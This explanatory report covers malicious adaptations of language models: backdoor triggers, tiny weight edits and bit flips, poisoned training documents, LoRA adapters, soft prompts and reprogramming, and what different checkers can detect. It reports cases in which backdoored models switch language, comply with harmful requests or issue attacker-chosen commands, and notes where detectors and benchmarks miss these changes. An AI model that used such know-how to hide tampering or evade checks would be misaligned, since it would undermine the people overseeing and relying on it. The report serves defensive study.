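# How small a malicious change to a language model can be, and which checks can find it

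## What can be changed in a language model, and what a checker can see

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Instead of training one from scratch, most organisations download a published model, or rent access to one, and adapt it to their own work, often with files made by strangers. Lelle (2026) notes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of small add-on files for language models. Many users install these files after little more than a quick trial. A malicious adaptation is one made to produce behaviour that the model's user has not agreed to and would object to. Whether a checker can find it depends on where the change is in the model and on what the checker can see.

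### From a sentence to a probability

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for such models. A convenient example is Gaperon, a family of open French-English models from the French research institute Inria. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact dimensions of the mid-sized model, which has about eight billion parameters. We can follow an example from Wollowski's teaching slides *Transformers* (2024) through this model: "Thanks for all the", with "fish" as a possible next word.

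A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Gaperon's list has 128,256 entries. If each of the four words is one token, the sentence becomes four whole numbers, each giving a token's position in the list. The model uses each number to look up a row of 4,096 values in a table. This row is a vector called the token's embedding. The model then computes with these four vectors.

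The vectors pass through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step, split among 32 parallel units called heads, mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector for "the" comes to include information from "Thanks". A feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector at that position. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, including the probability of "fish". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

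A model's weights, or parameters, are the values stored in all these tables and matrices, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for each input and then discards.

The most obvious way to change a model is to change its weights, either by further training (fine-tuning), which shifts many of them a little, or by direct editing, which alters a chosen few. The altered file has the same size and format as the original, so neither reveals the change. A change can also come in a separate add-on, usually a LoRA adapter, which is a small file that the software combines with some of the weight matrices when it loads the model.

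An attacker can also change the model's input and leave every weight alone. The embedding table has only 128,256 rows, but the layers will process any vector of 4,096 values, including one that matches no word. A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors that the software places before the user's text. Each vector contains about one two-millionth as many values as the model has weights. Prefix tuning is similar but supplies learned vectors at every layer.

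Someone could also hide a malicious change in the code that defines the model's layers. This code is comparatively easy to check, because most models follow a few well-known designs and any departure from them needs an explanation.

### What makes an adaptation malicious

None of these operations is suspicious in itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines fine-tuning as adapting a pre-trained model to a specific task or domain. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters and a saboteur who fine-tunes it to recommend a wrong dose use the same tools and leave the same kind of trace in the model's numbers, which do not record the purpose of the change. A check can therefore show that a model differs from its original or behaves oddly on certain inputs, but the checker must also know what the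 owner authorised before calling the difference malicious.

Accidental flaws make sabotage harder to identify. Models pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grass, and an outsider can sometimes exploit a shortcut just as if someone had planted it. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, produced 19,264 test models, about half of them sabotaged. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false positives as a major issue throughout the programme, because detectors kept flagging models that were only badly trained. Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental flaws from their taxonomy by definition, but that definition doesn't help a checker tell whether a flaw in a suspicious model was planted.

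A user's own prompt is easier to exclude. Even if it gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer, it changes no weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, the user has query access, whereas altering the parameters requires model control. Text or vectors that a service attaches to every request do count as an adaptation, even though the weights are unchanged, because they persist and affect people who never see them.

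Most of the ways a malicious change can get into a model are ordinary commercial ones. *SpecGuard* (2026), a study of detection in running services, lists fine-tuning by a third party, a malicious adapter, a model copy from a community site, and an update to a model already in use. Reese and colleagues add that an attacker could download a popular model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name.

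### A backdoor that only changes the language

The malicious adaptation that researchers have studied most is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. The word, phrase, topic or situation that sets it off is called the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives the usual formal statement, in which x is an ordinary input and g(x, t) is the same input with the trigger t applied. The backdoored model answers x normally and g(x, t) as the attacker has chosen. Ordinary testing uses inputs like x, so a model can pass all of it and still carry a backdoor.

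Gaperon's makers planted a harmless example in the model so that others could study it. If an English text ends with the three Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. A second Latin phrase makes it continue in German. Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 documents from outside the training data. The eight-billion-parameter model switched to French in 98.9% of cases and to German in 98.3%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched in about 90% of cases for each language. The training run covered trillions of tokens and included 25,600 sample texts for each phrase, each used once.

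Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, traced how a trigger phrase makes a language model switch languages. They ran the model on prompts that ended in a fake Latin phrase, swapped in one component's activations from a run with the real trigger phrase, and measured how much more probable the foreign-language continuation became. The trigger signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, or by about the eighth layer of a 32-layer model. They then ranked the attention heads by how much they mattered to the trigger, and separately by how much they mattered when the model simply continued a French or German text. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German. The backdoor mostly reuses parts that the model needs for ordinary work, so a check that looks for unusual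 activity may find little. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors behave the same way.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the same models, found components that respond to the trigger almost without error but have little influence on the output. Switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, so a checker may be able to spot a trigger without being able to disarm it.

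A trigger can be a fixed phrase, a random string, a writing style or a sentence pattern. Reese and colleagues describe work in which a whole topic, such as computer science, served as the trigger. An attacker needs a condition that seldom arises by chance, because a backdoor that fires in everyday use is soon discovered.

### Four positions for a checker

A checker has the best chance of finding a change if they have a trusted copy of the original model. Sometimes a hash is enough. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Lelle points out that anyone can verify a public base model this way. If the suspect model is expected to differ from the original because someone has fine-tuned it, the checker can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues report that having a single known source model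 made detection "significantly easier". However, comparing models can't reveal a change that is already in the trusted copy. Gaperon's French trigger was added during the original training, so a download of the official release would match its hash and still switch to French.

A buyer who receives a finished model from a contractor often has the weights and nothing to compare them with. TrojAI set out to address this situation. The buyer can look for statistical oddities in the weights, or run the model and work backwards towards an input that makes it misbehave. Someone who has downloaded an adapter is slightly better off. The checker Lelle describes has the adapter, a verified base model and a statement of what the adapter is for, and can try any input, but lacks the training data, the trigger and usually a clean adapter for the same task.

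Whoever hosts a model can also watch its activations while it runs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes a defender who intercepts incoming requests, inspects the intermediate values and has a few verified clean samples, but does not know the trigger. The defender does not have to guess it, because an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. But the check must work quickly on live traffic, at the moment when harm is possible. Some operators' checks use less than the full activations. *SpecGuard* relies on a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them, and its check logs only those decisions.

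In the last position, a customer reaches the model through an API, which takes in text and returns replies, sometimes with probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, ranks this as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should never have less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reports that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on it. Someone who has downloaded a model can be in much the same position. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers such a user, who has no original to compare the model with and in practice can only enter text and read the replies.

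### Why "undetectable" needs a longer sentence

A customer who sends ordinary English to Gaperon through an API will not notice its trigger, but anyone who happens to type the three trigger words will notice it easily. A claim that a change is undetectable is therefore definite only if it specifies the checker's access, the reference the checker can compare the model against, and the computing budget.

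What a checker can find depends on the computing budget. Trying every possible phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives about two quadrillion sequences of just three tokens, and testing a thousand a second would take more than 60,000 years. Practical checks also vary widely in how long they take. One TrojAI team's weight-statistics method needed about ten minutes to judge all the models in a round of malware classifiers, but about 34 hours for a round of object detectors, where it was also much less accurate. Working backwards to the trigger takes even more computation, yet Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, particularly as the models grew. A method that fails within an hour may succeed within a week, so a paper that tested it for only an hour hasn't shown that a longer run would fail. Even the strict cryptographic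 definition of "undetectable" specifies what the checker has access to and how long the checker may compute.

### Scoring a check

Most checks produce a score, and the operator flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. As a made-up example, suppose a check examines 220 models, 20 of which carry a malicious adaptation.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered models | 17 | 3 | 20 |
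| Clean models | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Recall is the share of tampered models that the check flags, here 17 out of 20, or 85%. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, here 4 out of 200, or 2%. Lowering the threshold would flag more tampered models but also more clean ones.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, so it covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The table gives 20 × 200 = 4,000 such pairs. If the tampered model scores higher in 3,680 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TrojAI adopted AUC as its main measure after its first choice penalised detectors that were usually right but gave badly calibrated probabilities.

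A good AUC does not show how a check will perform at the one threshold its operator has to pick, so recall and the false positive rate are worth looking for too. For a test of adapters by their behaviour, using inputs that did not resemble the trigger, Lelle reports an AUC of about 0.92 and recall of 83 to 87% with no false positives. The group contained only 34 adapters, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the recall by at least three percentage points. With so few clean adapters, finding no false positives is also compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

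The number of false alarms also depends on whether the check is run on whole models or on single requests. A company that vets ten downloaded models a month, with a false positive rate of 2%, will lose an afternoon to a false alarm about once every five months. At the same rate, a service that checks a million requests a day will raise about 20,000 false alarms daily.

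## How small published changes to the weights have been

Researchers have changed how a language model behaves by training 13 numbers, by editing 6,144 weights and by adding 250 documents to its training data. We can't rank these changes by size, because each figure counts something different. Checks also measure size in different ways. If a change shifts every weight very slightly, a program that counts altered weights will report a large change, while one that measures total magnitude may miss it. Published work uses seven main measures of size.

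| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Numbers trained | The values that the training process was free to adjust |
| Stored weights altered | The entries in the model's file that differ from the original |
| Bits altered | The binary digits that differ; one weight usually takes up 16 |
| Rank | The independent directions in which the update to a matrix acts |
| Norm | The overall magnitude of the update: the square root of the sum of its squared entries, often given as a percentage of the same figure for the original matrix |
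| Poisoned examples | The training texts that an attacker planted |
| Change in outputs | How far the model's probabilities move, averaged over a chosen set of inputs |

### A small file that alters a whole matrix

A LoRA adapter can be small by some of these measures and large by others. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula. If W is an original weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

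W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only the r(d + k) numbers in A and B. The rank of the update is at most r.

Suppose r is 1, B is the column (2, 1, 3) and A is the row (1, 4, 2), and ignore the scaling factor. The product BA is a three-by-three matrix with the rows (2, 8, 4), (1, 4, 2) and (3, 12, 6). Six numbers determine all nine entries. Every row is a multiple of (1, 4, 2), which is what rank 1 means.

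The saving is greater for larger matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with about eight billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 1, LoRA trains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers for it, or one for every 2,048 weights. At rank 16 it trains 131,072, or one for every 128. At two bytes per number, the rank-1 update takes up 16 kilobytes and the full matrix about 34 megabytes. But as in the small example, the product is the same size as the full matrix, so even the rank-1 update can change every weight.

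Neither the number of changed entries nor the rank of an update measures its strength. Doubling α doubles the norm but leaves the rank unchanged. In one of the tampered models described in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 22.47 million of the 22.54 million entries in a matrix (99.7%) had changed, but the change was only 0.54% by norm.

Ordinary training can produce the opposite pattern, a high-rank change that alters few weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after this stage and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same. In DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, 86% of the weights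 were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

Reinforcement learning leaves most of the weights untouched and alters far fewer than supervised training does, but its updates have close to the highest possible rank. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it, the average rank of the update matrices was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. A checker who looked only for low-rank updates, the kind that LoRA leaves, would therefore miss these changes.

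### Some of the unchanged weights are a product of rounding

The count of altered weights also depends on how the file stores numbers. Most current models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078, so if a training step would raise a weight from 1 to 1.003, the stored value rounds back to 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest change that alters the stored value at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Many reinforcement learning steps are normally smaller than that.

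In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the same training in a 32-bit format, which can record much smaller differences. The resulting models performed identically, but no weights were left unchanged. They concluded that rounding had made the updates look sparse.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that most of the effect vanishes at higher precision but argues that precision alone can't explain it. According to the paper, updates land in much the same places from run to run, and rounding makes this pattern visible by erasing the smallest updates. This fits a result from Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained the same model twice with different random seeds. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

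Under either explanation, a checker who reads that a change touched 14% of the weights also needs to know the number format and the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so some of the weights they counted as unchanged had changed slightly.

### Measuring the outputs instead

An alternative is to ignore the weights and measure how much the model's answers change. The usual quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives a possible output y the probability p₀(y) and the changed model gives it p(y), the divergence for one input is

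KL = Σ p₀(y) · log( p₀(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. Researchers then average it over a set of inputs.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measures of a change's size predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They first took a small network that could classify pictures of digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of the size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, and some small weight changes did more damage than large ones.

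The relationship was weaker in language models, at 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also tested language models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between the divergence and the loss of other abilities. The change in outputs therefore seems to predict side effects better than the size of the weight change does, but imperfectly.

Both studies dealt with benign training, whose side effects show up on ordinary tasks. A backdoor is harder to measure this way because the average divergence can be close to zero on a million ordinary sentences and very large on the few that contain the trigger.

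### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how few numbers they could train in a benign adaptation of a model. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The main task was GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems.

Ordinary LoRA can't go very low, because even at rank 1 it needs a separate row and column for every matrix it adapts. Morris and colleagues put its minimum at about three million numbers for an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family. Their own method, TinyLoRA, fixes almost everything in the update beforehand:

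W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix W and describe the few directions in which W acts most strongly (two in the main experiments). Each P is a small, fixed matrix of random numbers. Training sets only the values v₁ to vᵤ, which determine how much of each random matrix goes into the mixture. Many weight matrices share the same values of v, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

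Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%, and training a single number added about four percentage points. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from how much information the model has to absorb under each method. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal from one attempt is whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. A worked solution contains far more information, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right, and supervised training cannot separate that wording from what matters.

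The 13 numbers control updates to attention and feed-forward matrices throughout the network, and each update spreads over a whole matrix. If someone merges the updates into the model's file, a comparison with the original could therefore show differences in billions of weights rather than 13, apart from those that rounding removes. The 26 bytes store only the 13 trained numbers, so reproducing the adapted model also requires the base model, the same random matrices and the code that combines them.

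Other results in the paper make the gain look smaller. In separate runs on a harder set of training problems, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2%, a starting figure taken from an earlier study, to 91.8%. That is a gain of under four points instead of 15. Across six mathematical tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full training. The 13 numbers therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

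Morris and colleagues theorize that the required knowledge was already in the model's weights and that training changed only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's original training included similar problems.

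In a follow-up on ten models from four families, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tried different values for the trained numbers and counted correct answers. With one to four trained numbers, this search generally matched or beat reinforcement learning. So the result does not depend on one training algorithm, but all the tests were again mathematical.

Neither study trained a backdoor, and their arithmetic results don't show whether one could be trained by changing so few numbers. The Qwen model already solved three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and training raised that share. A backdoor has to add a response that the model would not otherwise give, which could take many more numbers.

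### Harmful edits

Apart from poisoned adapters and soft prompts, most reports of very small harmful changes describe direct edits to the stored weights. In an early example, *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed the embedding of one word in BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers mostly adapted to classify text. In the version they used, a word's embedding is 768 of the model's about 110 million numbers. The altered classifiers almost always gave the attacker's chosen label when the word appeared.

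The classifiers' predictions stayed exactly the same on text without that word, because the model never looked up the altered row. Even measuring how much the outputs changed on such text would therefore have found nothing, but comparing the file with the original would have revealed the altered row at once.

Three years later, *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported backdoor success rates of up to 100% on larger models that generate text, using only 15 samples. The model's ordinary performance hardly changed, and the backdoor survived further fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers also inserted a backdoor into GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, by conventional fine-tuning on poisoned data. This backdoor worked 74% of the time with 15 samples and 99% with all 67,349 available samples. In both cases, the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by at least a quarter,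 which a routine test could have revealed.

Li and colleagues used 15 samples to make their edit, but the number of samples does not determine how many weights an edit changes. They describe the edit as adjusting "a subset of parameters". A checker who has only the finished model also can't count the samples.

More recently, Liu and colleagues reported that changing 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion parameters (0.0005%) made a trigger reverse the model's verdict on at least 99.8% of positive reviews. They found that routine benchmarks did not reveal the change, but they did not run a dedicated backdoor detector. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing at most 25 bits made ten open models comply with most of the harmful requests in a standard test.

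The 25-bit change and TinyLoRA's 26-byte (208-bit) update are not comparable in size because they are measured differently. The first figure counts the bits in the stored model that differ from the original, so at most 25 weights change. TinyLoRA's 208 bits are a compressed description of an update that can alter billions of weights.

### Counting poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by contributing to its training data. Earlier work usually expressed the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion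 parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same although the share fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues judged success by how much perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in the poisoned models.

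In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether a backdoor worked. Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the result held as they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The Gaperon team used about a hundred times as many texts for each trigger phrase, but they were not looking for the smallest number that would work.

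Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a harder behaviour, in which the finished model, working as an agent that issues commands to a computer, would run a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor had to survive three further stages of clean training. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

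With one type of trigger and poison making up 0.1% of the training data, their four-billion-parameter model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts. With another type, it did so on 10.5%, averaged over three runs. One of those three runs had reached 20%, but when they reduced its poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts.

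That last figure comes from a single run, and a run with about 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests the weak backdoor was real. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning even at the 0.1% level.

The finding of a near-constant number therefore covers particular simple behaviours and does not show that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. But Hu and colleagues do not refute it, since they trained all their models on the same amount of text and so did not test whether the number of documents needed grows with the amount of training data.

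Results also vary between models when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes fine-tuning 12 models, ranging from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on sets in which ten examples, or 1%, were poisoned. The poisoned examples were meant to create a bias that appeared only on one kind of task. The average success rate was 38.8%, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in the configuration where the attack worked best on them. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

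The number of poisoned documents can't be converted into a number of altered weights. When the poison is in the original training data, as with Gaperon's triggers, no clean version of the model exists for comparison. Someone could train a second model without the poisoned documents, but small differences early in training spread, so the two models could differ in nearly all their weights for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

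### No proven minimum

None of these studies proves a minimum size for a change to a language model. The successful attempts show that a change of a given size was enough to produce a particular behaviour in a particular model. Other attempts failed, such as the 100 documents that did not produce gibberish, but proving a minimum would require ruling out every other way of making a change of the same size.

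Ordinary LoRA has to train at least three million numbers on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but this limit comes from the way LoRA builds its updates. TinyLoRA builds them differently and reduces the number to one. Any proven minimum would have to specify what is being counted, because a limit on trained numbers would imply nothing about altered bits or poisoned documents.

Larger models do not clearly need larger changes. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of their best performance. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed was roughly constant across model sizes, while Hu and colleagues found that the same amount of poison worked better on larger models. *PoisonForge* reports no consistent relationship with model size. A checker therefore can't assume that a change is harmless because it is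 a tiny fraction of a large model.

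## Changes made only to the input: reprogramming, soft prompts and prefixes

Some adaptations change a model's behavior by adding a learned pattern of numbers to the user's input, without changing any stored weights. The model's file stays identical to the original, so any measure that compares their weights gives zero, and only the size of the pattern can be measured. How much a pattern can do seems to depend less on its size than on the model that receives it.

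### Reprogramming an image classifier

The first demonstrations used image recognition. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, and made them perform other tasks. Their method has three parts. An input map turns an example of the new task into an image that the network accepts. The network, with its weights fixed, computes its usual output. An output map then translates that output into an answer to the new task. If f is the fixed network and g is the task that the attacker wants, the aim is

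h_out( f( h_in(x) ) ) ≈ g(x)

The simplest task was counting. Each example was a 36-by-36-pixel picture with one to ten white squares. The input map placed it in the middle of a 299-by-299-pixel image and filled the rest with a coloured frame. The output map was a fixed list in which "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. Training adjusted only the frame, which holds about 264,000 numbers and was the same for every picture. The six networks then counted correctly 97.6% to 99.99% of the time.

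The reprogrammed networks correctly classified 95% to 98% of handwritten digits, but only 59% to 69% of small colour photographs in ten categories, where guessing would have given 10%. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 97% when the researchers shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, leaving no visible shape, so the new examples did not have to look like photographs.

A constant pattern in the input can change what a neural network does with the rest of the input because the network contains non-linear steps, in which the effect of one part of the input depends on the other parts. Reprogramming relies on these steps and would not work on a linear model. Such a model's output for an input x and a pattern p is v·x + w·p. The second term is the same for every x, so the pattern shifts every output by the same amount but can't change how the model treats x.

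### From pictures to words

Pixels can take almost any value, but text consists of separate tokens. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the frame with a learned substitution table, which exchanges each token of the new text for one in the fixed classifier's vocabulary. The replacement also depends on the neighbouring tokens.

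In one experiment, the fixed classifier sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for, and the researchers made it identify the origin of surnames. The table turned "Murphy" into a meaningless string of words that included "world", "live" and "city". The classifier labelled the string as a question about a location, the label that stood for Scottish.

Neekhara and colleagues tested 15 combinations of network and task. They reached accuracies of 84% to 99.7% with access to the classifier's weights, and 69% to 95% when they could see only the labels it returned.

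The researchers tested whether the table could have solved the new tasks without the classifier's help. They trained a one-layer network that used the same number of neighbouring tokens as the table, and it scored between 72% and 84% on the three new tasks. Every classifier they had reprogrammed with access to its weights scored higher than this network on each task, so the fixed model was contributing something.

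### Whether the fixed model has to be trained

Early experiments suggested that reprogramming relies on what a network has already learned, in which case the network's existing abilities would limit what an attacker can do. When Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit task on six networks with random weights, five scored between 10% and 45%, although the sixth reached 93%. In all 15 combinations that Neekhara and colleagues tested, untrained text classifiers did worse than trained ones, scoring from 28% to 93%. But the gap was sometimes small. Two untrained networks reached 84% when judging whether Arabic tweets were positive or negative, less than three percentage points below the trained versions.

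Both teams suspected that the random weights were badly scaled. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, and its default settings leave the activations unchanged. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, followed up on the suspicion by passing 50 images of random noise through each network so that these layers could record averages, and then froze the network.

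The networks had still learned nothing about pictures, but with a suitable pattern they classified digits with 72% to 92% accuracy. In these runs Englert and Lazić also blended the digit with the pattern instead of putting the pattern around it, which may account for some of the improvement.

They also proved two results about simpler, two-layer networks. If the weights are random and the network is no wider than its input, some pattern achieves almost perfect accuracy on a simple two-way classification task when the input is large enough. But very long training on certain kinds of data can make reprogramming no more accurate than a coin toss on some tasks, whatever the pattern. Their experiments did not test this second result.

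Early claims that reprogramming needs a trained network were therefore too strong, at least for a task as easy as reading digits. The trained networks still scored higher, so training usually helps.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

In a language model, learned vectors can serve the same purpose as the frame. The simplest version is the soft prompt, a set of vectors that the first layer processes as if they were extra tokens at the start of the user's text. Training adjusts only these vectors.

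Prefix tuning also supplies vectors inside the model, at the attention step of every layer. In that step, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the values. With a soft prompt, the model computes the keys and values layer by layer from the input vectors. A prefix supplies them directly, so it can include keys and values that no input would produce.

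Li and Liang (2021) introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* and measured how much the extra access improves results. One of their tasks was to turn a list of facts about a restaurant, such as its name, type and price, into a sentence. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with descriptions written by people. Fine-tuning all the weights of a GPT-2 model scored 68.2. A prefix with about a thousandth as many numbers scored 69.7, while learned vectors at the input alone scored at most 62.2.

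The prefix did less well at summarising news articles, where it fell slightly short of full fine-tuning even when it held 2% as many numbers as the model. Making the prefix longer helped only up to about 10 positions for the restaurant task and 200 for the summaries.

In a model with about eight billion weights, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors holds 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. A prefix of 10 positions needs a key and a value for each position in each layer, so it holds 10 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 2,621,440 numbers, 32 times as many as the soft prompt.

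| Adaptation | Numbers | Size at two bytes each | Share of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | 164 kilobytes | 0.001% |
| Prefix, 10 positions | 2,621,440 | 5.2 megabytes | 0.03% |
| Smallest ordinary LoRA adapter | about 3 million | 6 megabytes | 0.04% |

The prefix figure assumes standard attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Many recent models share one set among several heads. If four heads share a set, the same prefix holds 655,360 numbers.

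These methods train more numbers than the smallest known adaptations do. Even one soft prompt vector holds 315 times as many numbers as the 13 trained in the TinyLoRA experiments.

### Limits that more vectors do not remove

Because a soft prompt acts on the user's text only through attention, some tasks are out of its reach. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove this for a model with a single layer. Let x be the vector at the current position, X the user's whole input and P the prompt. With one attention head, the output of the attention step is

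Att(x, [P, X]) = (1 − λ) · Att(x, X) + λ · Att(x, P)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. The prompt therefore moves the original output towards Att(x, P), which depends on the prompt and on x but not on the rest of the user's input.

Suppose two inputs end in the same token but differ before it, and each must lead to its own result at the last position. For each input, the point has to lie on the straight line from the original output through the desired result, at or beyond that result. Since both inputs end in the same token, the prompt gives the same point for both, so that point must lie where the two lines meet. Wang and colleagues construct pairs of examples for which no such point exists. Adding vectors to the prompt doesn't help, because it still produces only one point.

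An experiment confirmed this in a very small model whose vectors had ten values each. Beyond a certain length, longer prompts stopped reducing the error. A small LoRA update to the feed-forward step learned the same two examples almost perfectly.

They also prove that, in one-layer models, memorising some sets of n examples requires at least n prompt vectors, as long as n is smaller than the model's width. For example, in a one-layer model of width 4,096, a prompt of 20 vectors could not memorise certain sets of 21 examples.

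Wang and colleagues leave extending the two-example proof to real language models, which have dozens of layers, for later work. They also prove a seemingly opposite result, that a transformer can be built that, with a suitable prompt, approximates any function in a broad class of smooth functions as closely as desired.

The construction works because the model already contains every function that anyone might want, up to a small rounding error, and the prompt only selects one. Even if a function takes one number and returns one number, each rounded to ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible functions. Nobody builds language models this way, so the result does not mean that a prompt can make an existing model compute any function.

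### One coin or two

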